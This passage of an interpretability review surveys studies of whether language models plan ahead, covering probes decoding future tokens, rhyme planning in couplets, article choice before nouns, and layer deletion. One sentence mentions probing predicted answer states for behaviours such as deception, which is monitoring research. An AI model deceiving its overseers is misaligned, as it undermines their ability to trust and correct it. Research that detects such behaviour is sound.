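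fMRI may also favour certain layers. In the stories that Caucheteux and colleagues used, speakers said about four words during each scan, so rapidly changing content would blur together while a topic would remain visible. Middle layers could score well partly because their content persists from word to word. The electrodes are much faster and still favour the middle layers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

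Ryskina and colleagues come closest to identifying the shared content. They used scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", in sentences, in clouds of related words and in pictures. They looked for voxels that responded similarly to a concept in all three formats. The states of 15 models predicted responses in those voxels better than in other voxels, even in brain areas that respond only weakly to language. This supports the view that the models represent meanings that stay the same across different wordings, and even between words and pictures. But the participants always saw the concept word, and the models received the same material, so the match concerns the meaning of something already in the input.

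## How much future text can be decoded from an inner layer

Researchers can test forecasting more directly by saving an inner state, letting the model continue writing, and trying to recover the continuation from the saved state. Success doesn't prove that the state contained a forecast, because the decoder may work out the continuation by itself, or the text so far may make the continuation so predictable that a good description of that text would be enough.

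### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to decode future text from the inner layers of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City". They asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York" as well as "New".

"Future Lens" compares four ways to decode later tokens from a single hidden state in GPT-J. Two are linear maps. One maps the hidden state directly to a score for every token, and the other predicts the model's final-layer state at a later position and applies the unembedding to it. The other two decoders use GPT-J itself. They copy the hidden state into the same layer of a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. If the model then writes "New York City", the hidden state must have carried at least a strong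 clue to that phrase. One version uses fixed prompts, and the other uses ten token vectors that the researchers trained to bring out the continuation.

The table shows how often each decoder, at its best layer, matched what GPT-J went on to write.

| Decoder | Next token | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear, to a later final state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
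| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A baseline that used only how often one token follows another predicted the token two ahead correctly 20.1% of the time. The linear maps scored 7 to 9 percentage points higher, and the learned prompt scored 28 points higher. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was easier to predict than average.

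The fixed prompt's accuracy rises with distance because both prompt-based decoders also receive the tokens that GPT-J generated in between. When they predict the fourth token, they already have the first three, so 46.9% isn't the accuracy of a prediction from a single state. The linear maps receive only the state, so their drop from just under 30% to about 15% better measures how far ahead a state can predict. The prompt-based decoders also pass the state through GPT-J's remaining layers, which can add information. If the state held only "the location of Madison Square Garden", those layers could still supply "New York".

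The learned prompt worked best on states from layer 14, while the next token was easiest to read at the last layer. Pal and colleagues conclude that the middle layers encode the later tokens. But part of the peak at layer 14 comes from the method, because a state copied into the last layer can't affect later positions. The linear maps don't have this limitation. At layer 14, the linear map to the final state at a later position was right about 25% of the time, which is below its best result at another layer.

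Accuracy also depended on how predictable the text was. The learned prompt correctly predicted the token two positions ahead 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. Names that span several tokens, such as "New York City", were no easier to decode than other text.

### How quickly exact tokens fade

Probes don't seem to decode ordinary text any further ahead in much larger models. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families to predict tokens up to eight places ahead. Accuracy fell with every step. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

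This may underestimate how far ahead text can be decoded, because the probe had little training data for its size. A probe that maps the 5,120 numbers of a Qwen3-32B state to 151,936 tokens has almost 800 million weights, and the researchers trained it on 1,000 passages. In rhyming couplets, the same kind of probe predicted the rhyme word from the state at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier, much better than it predicted ordinary text eight tokens ahead. Rhyme words may be easier to predict because only a few words fit and the word that sets the rhyme is already in the text.

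In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) decoded states with a small nonlinear network that converts a state into a form the model's own unembedding can read, so the decoder doesn't have to learn the vocabulary from scratch. They applied it to chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, on 12 tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks, the decoder's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for only the next two tokens. By their numbering, the first of these is the ordinary next token.

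The horizon was longer in tasks such as Parity, where the model counts digits in a regular pattern that is easy to continue. These figures come from the last layer, which is trained only to predict the next token, so it may be possible to decode somewhat more distant text from earlier layers.

Grammar forces a model to look ahead when it chooses between "a" and "an", because the choice depends on the first sound of the following word. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, fitted a map from the state just before the article to the final state at the article, from which the model predicts the following word. The map could only rotate the state and add a constant, so it could not amplify a faint signal. In the late layers of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the right word was among the top five predictions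 about 90% of the time.

Kim and Lee kept only cases in which the model's first choice was right for both the article and the word after it, so the 90% applies to predictable words. But they selected the control positions in the same way, and the map did much worse there. The models therefore seem to predict further ahead when the next token depends on it. They also use that prediction to choose the article. When the researchers changed the part of the state that marks a vowel or consonant sound, the model switched articles in roughly 84 to 90% of cases at the most effective layer. Many words share that property, so it is broader than a token, but it has nothing to do with meaning.

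### Measuring the horizon without a probe

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object that a probe's score mixes what the state contains with what the probe has learned. They compress all the inner states of a prompt into a single code from a limited set, and do the same for the final state at each later position. Then they count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information,

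$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

The codes are trained to reconstruct the states, so training does not reward them for predicting each other. But they discard most of the detail in the states, so the results show how the link between states changes with distance, not how much information the states hold.

The researchers trained small models, the size of the smallest GPT-3, on two artificial tasks. The first used sentences from an invented grammar, and the mutual information between the prompt and the later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the second, the prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order, and the model writes a path from a start to a goal. Here the information did not fade steadily, and on short paths the prompt's states contained more information about the second intermediate stop than about the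 first.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person who works backwards from the goal. However, the prompt lists the goal's neighbours, and the second stop must be one of them, so a good description of the prompt would also narrow the options for that stop.

In a further test, each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no stops shared between them. When the model wrote one correct path, the prompt's states contained more information about the other correct path than about the decoy, by a factor of 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. Copying the list of connections would not favour the correct path, so the model seems to have separated good routes from bad ones before writing. This isn't a forecast of its own text, though, because it never wrote the other path.

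### The topic of the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a whole paragraph by Llama 3.2 3B from the model's states at the blank line before it. One decoder copies the states of all layers at that position into a run with an otherwise empty prompt and has the model generate text. The other maps the states linearly to a text embedding, which a separate network turns into sentences.

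Each reconstruction was scored on its similarity to the real paragraph, with identical texts scoring 1. Reconstructions made by copying the states scored 0.43, and those made with the linear map scored 0.55. Text generated from an empty prompt scored 0.20, and adding the paragraph's first five tokens to the prompt raised the score to 0.50. The states at the blank line therefore help reconstruct the paragraph roughly as well as its first five tokens do.

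A language model then graded the subject and the details separately, and the decoders recovered the subject much better. With the linear map, 76% of the reconstructions were at least in a related field, compared with 4% for the empty prompt. But only 3% shared moderately detailed content with the original, and copying the states raised this to 15%. The figure was 79% when the model wrote the paragraph again from the prompt and everything before the blank line.

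Some of the recovered content may come from the decoders. The linear map feeds a network that produces complete sentences from any vector it receives, and the copied states include the one that determines the paragraph's first token, which is already a clue to the rest. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a capable decoder could infer plans that the model doesn't have.

The bigger problem is that a reader could often have named the field of the next paragraph from the text so far, especially since history and archaeology count as related fields. The prompts asked for pieces with a given title and a list of topics. None of the baselines measures how much could be predicted from the title or the previous paragraph without the states.

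A test on Gemma 2 9B suggests that the model doesn't carry the next topic while writing about the current one. For 20 pairs of topics, the researchers copied states from positions around the break between two paragraphs. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. The model apparently brings in the next topic around the break, which would be expected if later positions can look it up.

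### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues make the broadest claim about forecasts of this kind in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025). They trained small nonlinear probes on states from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, and which of four animals a story would feature. They also predicted which answer the model would give to a multiple-choice question after discussing it, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would correctly agree or disagree with a factual statement.

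The probes did better than chance on all six in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and usually did so on prompts from a different dataset too. They predicted length and reasoning steps much better in models trained to follow instructions than in the base versions. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes.

The models always chose their most likely token, so each prompt completely determined the response, including every property that the probes predicted. How much the probes' success shows therefore depends on how easily those properties can be predicted from the prompt alone. For example, a request for an essay leads to a longer reply than a request for a date, and a hard exam question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing but not with a classifier that reads the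 prompt, so the results don't show that the models had computed anything about their responses.

They also applied the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at first, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this pattern as an overall plan followed by more local writing. But they had trained the probes on states from the prompt, so the drop could also mean that states in the middle of a response store the same property in a different form.

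Studies of length show that such forecasts can depend heavily on the prompt. Xu and colleagues could predict the length of the reasoning well on Parity, where it grows with the number of digits in the question, but not reliably on a task where it depends on the route between two points of a graph. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a probe predicts the remaining length better when it is read at every position than when it makes one forecast at the end of the prompt and counts down from there. The estimate jumps when the model writes a word such as "Wait" and starts to correct itself, so it responds to the text as the model writes it.

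How well probes predict the final answer also depends on the task. In the parity task, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. One digit before the end of the count, the probes of Xu and colleagues gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97. On questions about common sense or general knowledge, the probes could predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning, but less accurately than the model answered without reasoning. These early predictions seem to reflect an initial guess more than where the reasoning will lead.

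### Does the state predict more than the text?

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that these studies lack. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model marked the main events and noted whether each changed a character's mind, a relationship or the story's world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted which of these changes the coming events would bring.

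For the next event, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which was 0.19 to 0.28 better than a guess based on how common each type of event is. They kept some advantage over this guess for at least four events. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on a separate model's embeddings of the story so far. The inner states beat both of the main text-based predictors by 0.04 to 0.09 for the next event, but never for later ones. A story full of quarrels is likely to contain more quarrels, and this can be predicted just as well from the text as from the inner states.

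The advantage for the next event is small but is some of the better evidence for abstract prediction. Events were 344 characters apart on average, so the probes were predicting something well beyond the range at which exact tokens are readable. Jung and colleagues note that a stronger reader of the text might eliminate the advantage. The result also doesn't show that the model prepares for later text, since it is consistent with both breadcrumbs and pre-caching.

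*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used early states to predict whether an answer would turn out to be correct. Across questions, a fine-tuned language model that read only the visible text did at least as well. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model decides to intervene, probes applied before the model began to reason did only modestly better than a classifier based on word counts. The probes' advantage was much larger after the reasoning.

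A decoder's own contribution can be just as important. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts a model's states during its answer from its states during the prompt, then probes the predicted states for behaviours such as deception. With one of the prediction networks, this worked better on all four groups of behaviour than probing the prompt's states directly, though some gains were small. The predicted states can't contain anything about a particular answer that the prompt's states lack, so the gain must come from what the network and the probes learned from other answers.

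### Horizon and depth

The table compares what researchers have decoded, how far ahead it lay and which layers worked best.

| Target | Distance | Best layers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact token | 2 to 4 tokens | Middle, with a learned prompt | Pal and colleagues |
| Word after "a" or "an" | 2 tokens | Late | Kim and Lee |
| Final states in web text | Next 2 tokens | Last | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues |
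| Topic | Next paragraph | 60 to 80% of depth | Pochinkov and colleagues |
| Final answer | End of the reasoning | About 75% of depth | Xu and colleagues |
| Length, reasoning steps | Whole response | Middle | Dong and colleagues |
| Story animal, chosen option | Whole response | Late | Dong and colleagues |
| Correctness of the answer | Whole response | All but the first few | Dong and colleagues |

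In ordinary text, exact tokens can be decoded up to about eight positions ahead, while topics and types of event can be decoded a paragraph or several events ahead. Abstract prediction implies this difference, but topics also change more slowly than words. Someone who knows that an article is about Mayan architecture can predict the subject of its next paragraph without predicting any of its sentences. Feature building therefore also implies that topics can be decoded further ahead than exact tokens.

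The middle layers have the clearest advantage for predicting length. *Don't Stop Me Now* (2024), a study of scheduling requests to language models, also predicted the remaining length best from layers 10 to 15 of 32. *LARFT* (2026) found that, at the first token of a response, the response's length was almost unreadable in the shallow layers and became readable quite suddenly around layer 10. Those models were following instructions about length, so they may have interpreted the instruction by layer 10.

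Pochinkov and colleagues looked for the layers that most affect the next paragraph's topic by combining two runs of a 42-layer model. The next paragraph was going to be about a kidney disease in one run and monster trucks in the other. At the blank line, they combined the lower layers' states from one run with the upper layers' states from the other, then checked which topic the model wrote about. Layers 25 to 35 had the most influence, and the layers below them had very little. However, each prompt had named its topic, so these may be the layers where attention brings the requested topic to the blank line, rather than layers that predict it.

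## Interventions on words the model has planned

A decoder can recover later text that the model isn't working towards, as with the model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a representation of a later word as latent planning only if it meets two conditions. It must cause the model to write that word (*forward planning*), and it must shape the words before it (*backward planning*). At least one other token must come before the planned word. A representation of "accountant" meets both conditions if it leads the model to write "an" rather than "a", and then "accountant".

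They applied the first condition to the animal in a story, one of the forecasts that Dong and colleagues had decoded. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence with a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, probes on the prompt's last state identified the coming animal with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced the states at that position, in all layers, with states from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The states at that position therefore predict the animal but mostly don't determine it, at least not from there. The words leading up to the animal weren't specific to it either, since a phrase such as "a small, curious" suits a fox and many other animals.

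### Transcoder features and circuit tracing

Before they can intervene on a planned word, researchers have to find where the model represents it. The individual units of a feed-forward block are a poor place to look, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate one feed-forward block with far more units, only a few of which are active at a time. From the block's input $h$ it computes

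$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \text{block output} \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each number in $z$ is the activity of one feature. The transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises. To intervene, they set a feature's activity to zero or multiply it to get a new list $z'$, then add $W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z'-z)$ to the real block's output.

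Circuit tracing estimates how the active features affect one another and the output on a particular text. It replaces the feed-forward blocks with transcoders and adds whatever the transcoders get wrong as fixed error terms. It also freezes the attention weights and the scale used in normalisation. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. If feature $s$ writes along direction $d_s$ and a later feature $t$ at the same position reads along direction $e_t$, then the contribution through the residual stream is, apart from the frozen scale,

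$$z_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s).$$

Attention heads carry similar contributions between positions. These links form a graph connecting the input words to the score of an output token. Researchers keep the strongest paths and group similar features by hand.

The graph can't explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens, because the method freezes the attention weights. The graph also describes the replacement network, so researchers have to test hypotheses drawn from it by changing features in the real model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are successes.

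### A rhyme chosen at the line break

One of those cases is a couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to all later layers. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Important parts of the graph for "rabbit" were at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", neither of which appears in the prompt. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining sound and meaning only when it reached the last word.

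When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line lost its comparison because the "rabbit" features at the line break promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". A second graph, traced back from the word "like", shows this effect. The "rabbit" representation therefore meets both conditions.

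The researchers also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in turn, and it affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the earlier words lead naturally to "green". After a first line about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" doesn't fit the rest of the line. Both lines end in the injected word, so the 70% figure measures forward planning but provides little evidence about backward planning.

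Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems studied. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. The swap of "fight" for "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, made with the Jacobian lens, is a second example, in a larger model from the same company.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the open Qwen-3 models, starting with a task where the planned word is much closer. Their prompts describe a person or thing, as in "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model has to continue with "a" or "an" and then the noun. Of the 458 descriptions in the dataset, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an".

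All the models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, which means little because "a" is the more common article. The test is how often they wrote "an" when it was correct. The table also shows how many features for the planned noun were active at the end of the prompt.

| Model size (parameters) | "An" when correct | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom any |
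| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often with size | Far fewer when the model is wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% | Many, whether right or wrong |

To test whether the features matter, the researchers set them to zero in cases the models had got right. The probability of "an" fell, but where "a" was correct, its probability hardly changed. In cases the models had got wrong, the researchers multiplied the features' activity by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Removing the same number of random features sometimes did harm, but boosting random features didn't help. Models seem to write "a" by default and to need the noun only to switch to "an".

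A feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly because their vectors overlap, which would hardly count as working backwards from a goal. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun's feature now did harm as often as good. The noun's feature must therefore act largely through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

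The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would require no planning, but a second task makes this less likely. The model reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and must write "is" or "are" before the number that remains. "Is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase, but features for "1" had a similar effect on the verb. Small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", which shows that a model can get the number right without planning for it when choosing the verb.

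The ability doesn't transfer to every similar task. In Spanish, where the model must choose between "el" and "la", it had few features for the planned noun, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, many nouns are preceded by a measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". On ten Chinese sentences, replacing the features for one noun with those for another changed the measure word to match in 20% of cases in the smallest model and about 52% in the largest. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, on tasks where planning reduces the training loss enough.

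### Qwen-3 finds the rhyme but rarely builds towards it

A test of planning over a longer distance used 985 first lines taken from couplets that a 32B Qwen-3 model wrote on 43 topics. Each of the other models was asked to write a second line. The 14B model rhymed exactly about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

In the larger models, the circuits usually showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Attention heads then copied the rhyme from there. The models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Boosting the end-of-line features early made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, with results such as "Beneath the gray lay stray".

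The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected features for a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so those features cause the later rhyme. The words between the end of the first line and the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

However, the changed words may not prepare for the new rhyme. To check, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been building towards that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from that line than from the original. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both. When steering was turned off, the model completed the lines written under steering with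 the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

The largest models did slightly better on these tests. A few of their circuits contained a feature for a particular word shortly before it was due, though this preparation covered only a short phrase rather than a whole line. One such feature, for "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting it in a children's story changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of such attempts produced a coherent sentence that contained the word and had adapted to it.

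### Storing a rhyme and using it

Ma and Rui distinguish two findings that are often both called a "plan". A state is *planning-compatible* if a probe can decode the upcoming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing it with the state from a poem with a different rhyme changes the rhyme the model writes.

In all three model families tested, the line break became more planning-compatible as models grew. The patching results were very different. For some of the 14 models, the table shows how often the new rhyme appeared after patching replaced the states of all layers at one position.

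| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching the rhyme word at the end of the first line had a strong effect in early layers. This effect disappeared around layer 30 of 62, where patching the line break began to have a strong effect. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads passed on from the rhyme word recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing the line break's whole state at the best layer. The patching experiments used only five pairs of poems, but steering vectors fitted on many more lines gave the same pattern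 for the largest model of each family.

Size alone can't explain the result, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and doesn't use the line break. Gemma's tokenizer treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while the other two families merge them. This difference can't explain the result either, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and show no effect.

The effect of patching the last word is weak evidence of planning, because the patch is much like editing the poem so that its first line ends in a different word, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that. Even the state at the line break in Gemma 3 27B may encode only the sound to be matched, which comes from the first line. When Ma and Rui patched in a state from a poem whose line ended in "dread", one completion ended in "bed", which rhymes with "dread" but appears in neither poem. They also measured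 only the final rhyme, so they didn't test for backward planning. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku are better evidence of a forecast because they represent possible endings.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a harder test of the line break in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He cut each poem off after its third line, injected features for a rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the fourth line. With one transcoder for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't change to match it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected "around" but still ends with the rhyme the poem called for.

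This result could be due to the features, which Jacopin had chosen by the words they promote, so he also ran a test without features. He took pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, and copied the model's whole state at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other. The first poem's rhyme then appeared in the second in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that chance could explain. The copied states did differ between the two poems, so the line break encoded which word had come before, but the model didn't use that information for the rhyme. This part of the study covers only Gemma 2.

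He also found that random directions had their greatest effect when he injected them at the last position of the prompt, so a peak at a single position doesn't show that the model makes its choice there. This objection doesn't apply to Haiku, because its peak was several words before the rhyme.

### Do small models plan?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a much more generous verdict. They call implicit planning universal in the 23 open models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method needs no transcoder. They averaged a model's states over lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme and added the difference, at one layer and one position:

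$$\tilde{h} = h + 1.5\,\big(\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old}}\big).$$

Intervening at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme to the new sound in every model, although less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming. Intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. So Maar and colleagues largely agree with Ma and Rui about what happens, but the two groups disagree about whether a representation at the rhyme word counts as a plan.

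Their evidence for backward planning comes from another test. They took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted the last word and hid the first line. The model had to finish the line with no sign that it was part of a couplet. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. When the line had been written under steering, they chose the new rhyme at a similar rate.

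Hanna and Ameisen found little preparation in some of the same Qwen-3 models, but their test measured something different. They left the first line in place, so the model could look up a rhyme again at the last word, which may have hidden any help from the words in between. Hiding the first line removes that problem but makes it harder to separate planning from topic. A first line that ends in "night" often leads to a second line about darkness, which may well end in "light" whether or not the model planned it. A steering vector averaged over lines that end in "night" or "bright" could also carry some of that topic. The preparation may also cover only the last few words. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that read the end of the first line carried 59 to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually mattered only towards the end of the second line.

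The studies also disagree about "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues steered the state at the question mark towards a different answer, and the article shifted to match in all 23 models. Kim and Lee also found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters use the sound of the coming word to choose the article. But in Hanna and Ameisen's study, the smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an". Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues gave two worked examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and kept only questions that small models answered well, while Hanna and Ameisen gave one random example. A small model may be able to choose the article from the noun but default to "a" unless the prompt includes an example with "an".

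### Plans in program code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also argue that planning isn't universal. They studied the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. Much like transcoders, these split a state into features, but they reconstruct that same state instead of the block's output. The team counts a feature as planning if it promotes a future token and if suppressing it removes that token from the output, changes the next token and changes at least one token in between.

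Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met the criteria. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. On 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues found planning on 13 and improvisation on 11, and gave the rest neither label. They couldn't decide some cases because the future token was already in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

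In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Just before it wrote a comma inside the sorting command, a feature was active for "1", the index the command would need a few tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1". But closing the bracket left no place for a "1", so almost any disturbance that made the model close it would have met the criteria.

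Another case, in which the task was to compute a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), is harder to accept as planning. The planning feature for the "2" in the formula first appeared at the word "find", in the first layer. The instructions begin with "Write a function to", so "find" presumably comes before any mention of which number to compute. A feature there can't be a plan for that formula, even if suppressing it changes the program.

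The base version of Gemma 2, which had no instruction training, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning that already exists. However, they had selected tasks that the instruction-trained model solved, so that model was guaranteed a perfect score, and the planned tasks may have been harder. In one planned task, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign feature produced the right answer, which fits the idea of two competing plans.

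### How abstract are these plans?

Nearly everything these studies found is a plan for one word, one number or one sound. A rhyme is broader than a token, because either "bed" or "dread" can complete it, but it has nothing to do with meaning. In the Haiku experiment, however, a poem about rain ended with "like a timid hare" after the researchers injected "rabbit". The injected feature may represent the animal, with the model choosing the word later, but a single line is weak evidence.

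The search methods also favour single words. Researchers identify a planning feature by whether it promotes a known later token or is active on texts that contain that token. They would miss a plan to end on a sad note or to use a recursive method unless the plan happened to promote a particular word.

The features for planned words aren't specific to planning either. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the "accountant" feature represents the word and also fires outside planning contexts. When they boosted such features in unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" directly before it. So finding the feature in a state doesn't show that the model is about to write the word. In the prompt about financial records, the description the model has just read also means "accountant". A network that only builds features would represent that meaning too, and later layers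 could use it to choose the article. "Habit" is harder to explain this way, since the line about the carrot suggests that word only through the sound of its ending.

Steering can also create a plan that the model would never have made, such as ending a poem about moonlight with "green". Haiku built a line around the word, which shows that later computations can use such a representation, but not that they normally receive one. Removing a representation that the model produced by itself gives better evidence. The "an" experiment does this most cleanly, because the researchers set the features to zero without injecting anything else, but the planned word comes immediately after the article. Suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku tests a plan for a more distant word, but Lindsey and colleagues generally suppress features by pushing them to negative values, which goes beyond removal.

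Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing circuits back from a direction that represents a kind of action, such as refusing a request, rather than from a single word. This could reveal more abstract plans, but few researchers have tried it.

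## What happens when layers are removed or reordered

Removing whole layers or running them in a different order is a cruder intervention than the experiments on planned words, which change only part of a state. It tests the claim that every layer produces a new level of abstraction from the level below. If layer 12 could work only on the kind of content that layer 11 produces, then removing layer 11 would give layer 12 and every later layer input they couldn't use. Skipping or swapping almost any layer should then ruin the model's predictions.

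### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, without retraining them. To delete layer $\ell$, they passed the residual stream through unchanged, so that $h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1}$ at every position. To swap two adjacent layers, they ran layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model on a million tokens of text.

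The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original accuracy, measured by how often their top-ranked token stayed the same, except when the change was at either end of the network. Without its first layer, a model spread its probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one in the middle of the network.

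Performance collapses when the first layer is deleted, but this is weak evidence that the layers form a hierarchy of levels. In Pythia, a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel, so the first feed-forward block receives information only from the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and deleting it gives all the later layers unfamiliar input.

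The robustness of the middle layers is evidence against a strict sequence in which each layer depends on the one before it. But even when the altered model's predictions match the original's 95% of the time, one token in twenty is different. Models with more layers were also more robust, as one would expect if each layer did a smaller share of the computation.

### Four proposed stages

From these results and further measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, Lad and colleagues propose that the network works in four stages.

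| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Early attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probes improve, but logit-lens predictions hardly do |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into next-token predictions | Lens predictions approach the final output from about the midpoint |
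| Residual sharpening | Removes features and tokens that no longer help | Units that lower token scores outnumber those that raise them |

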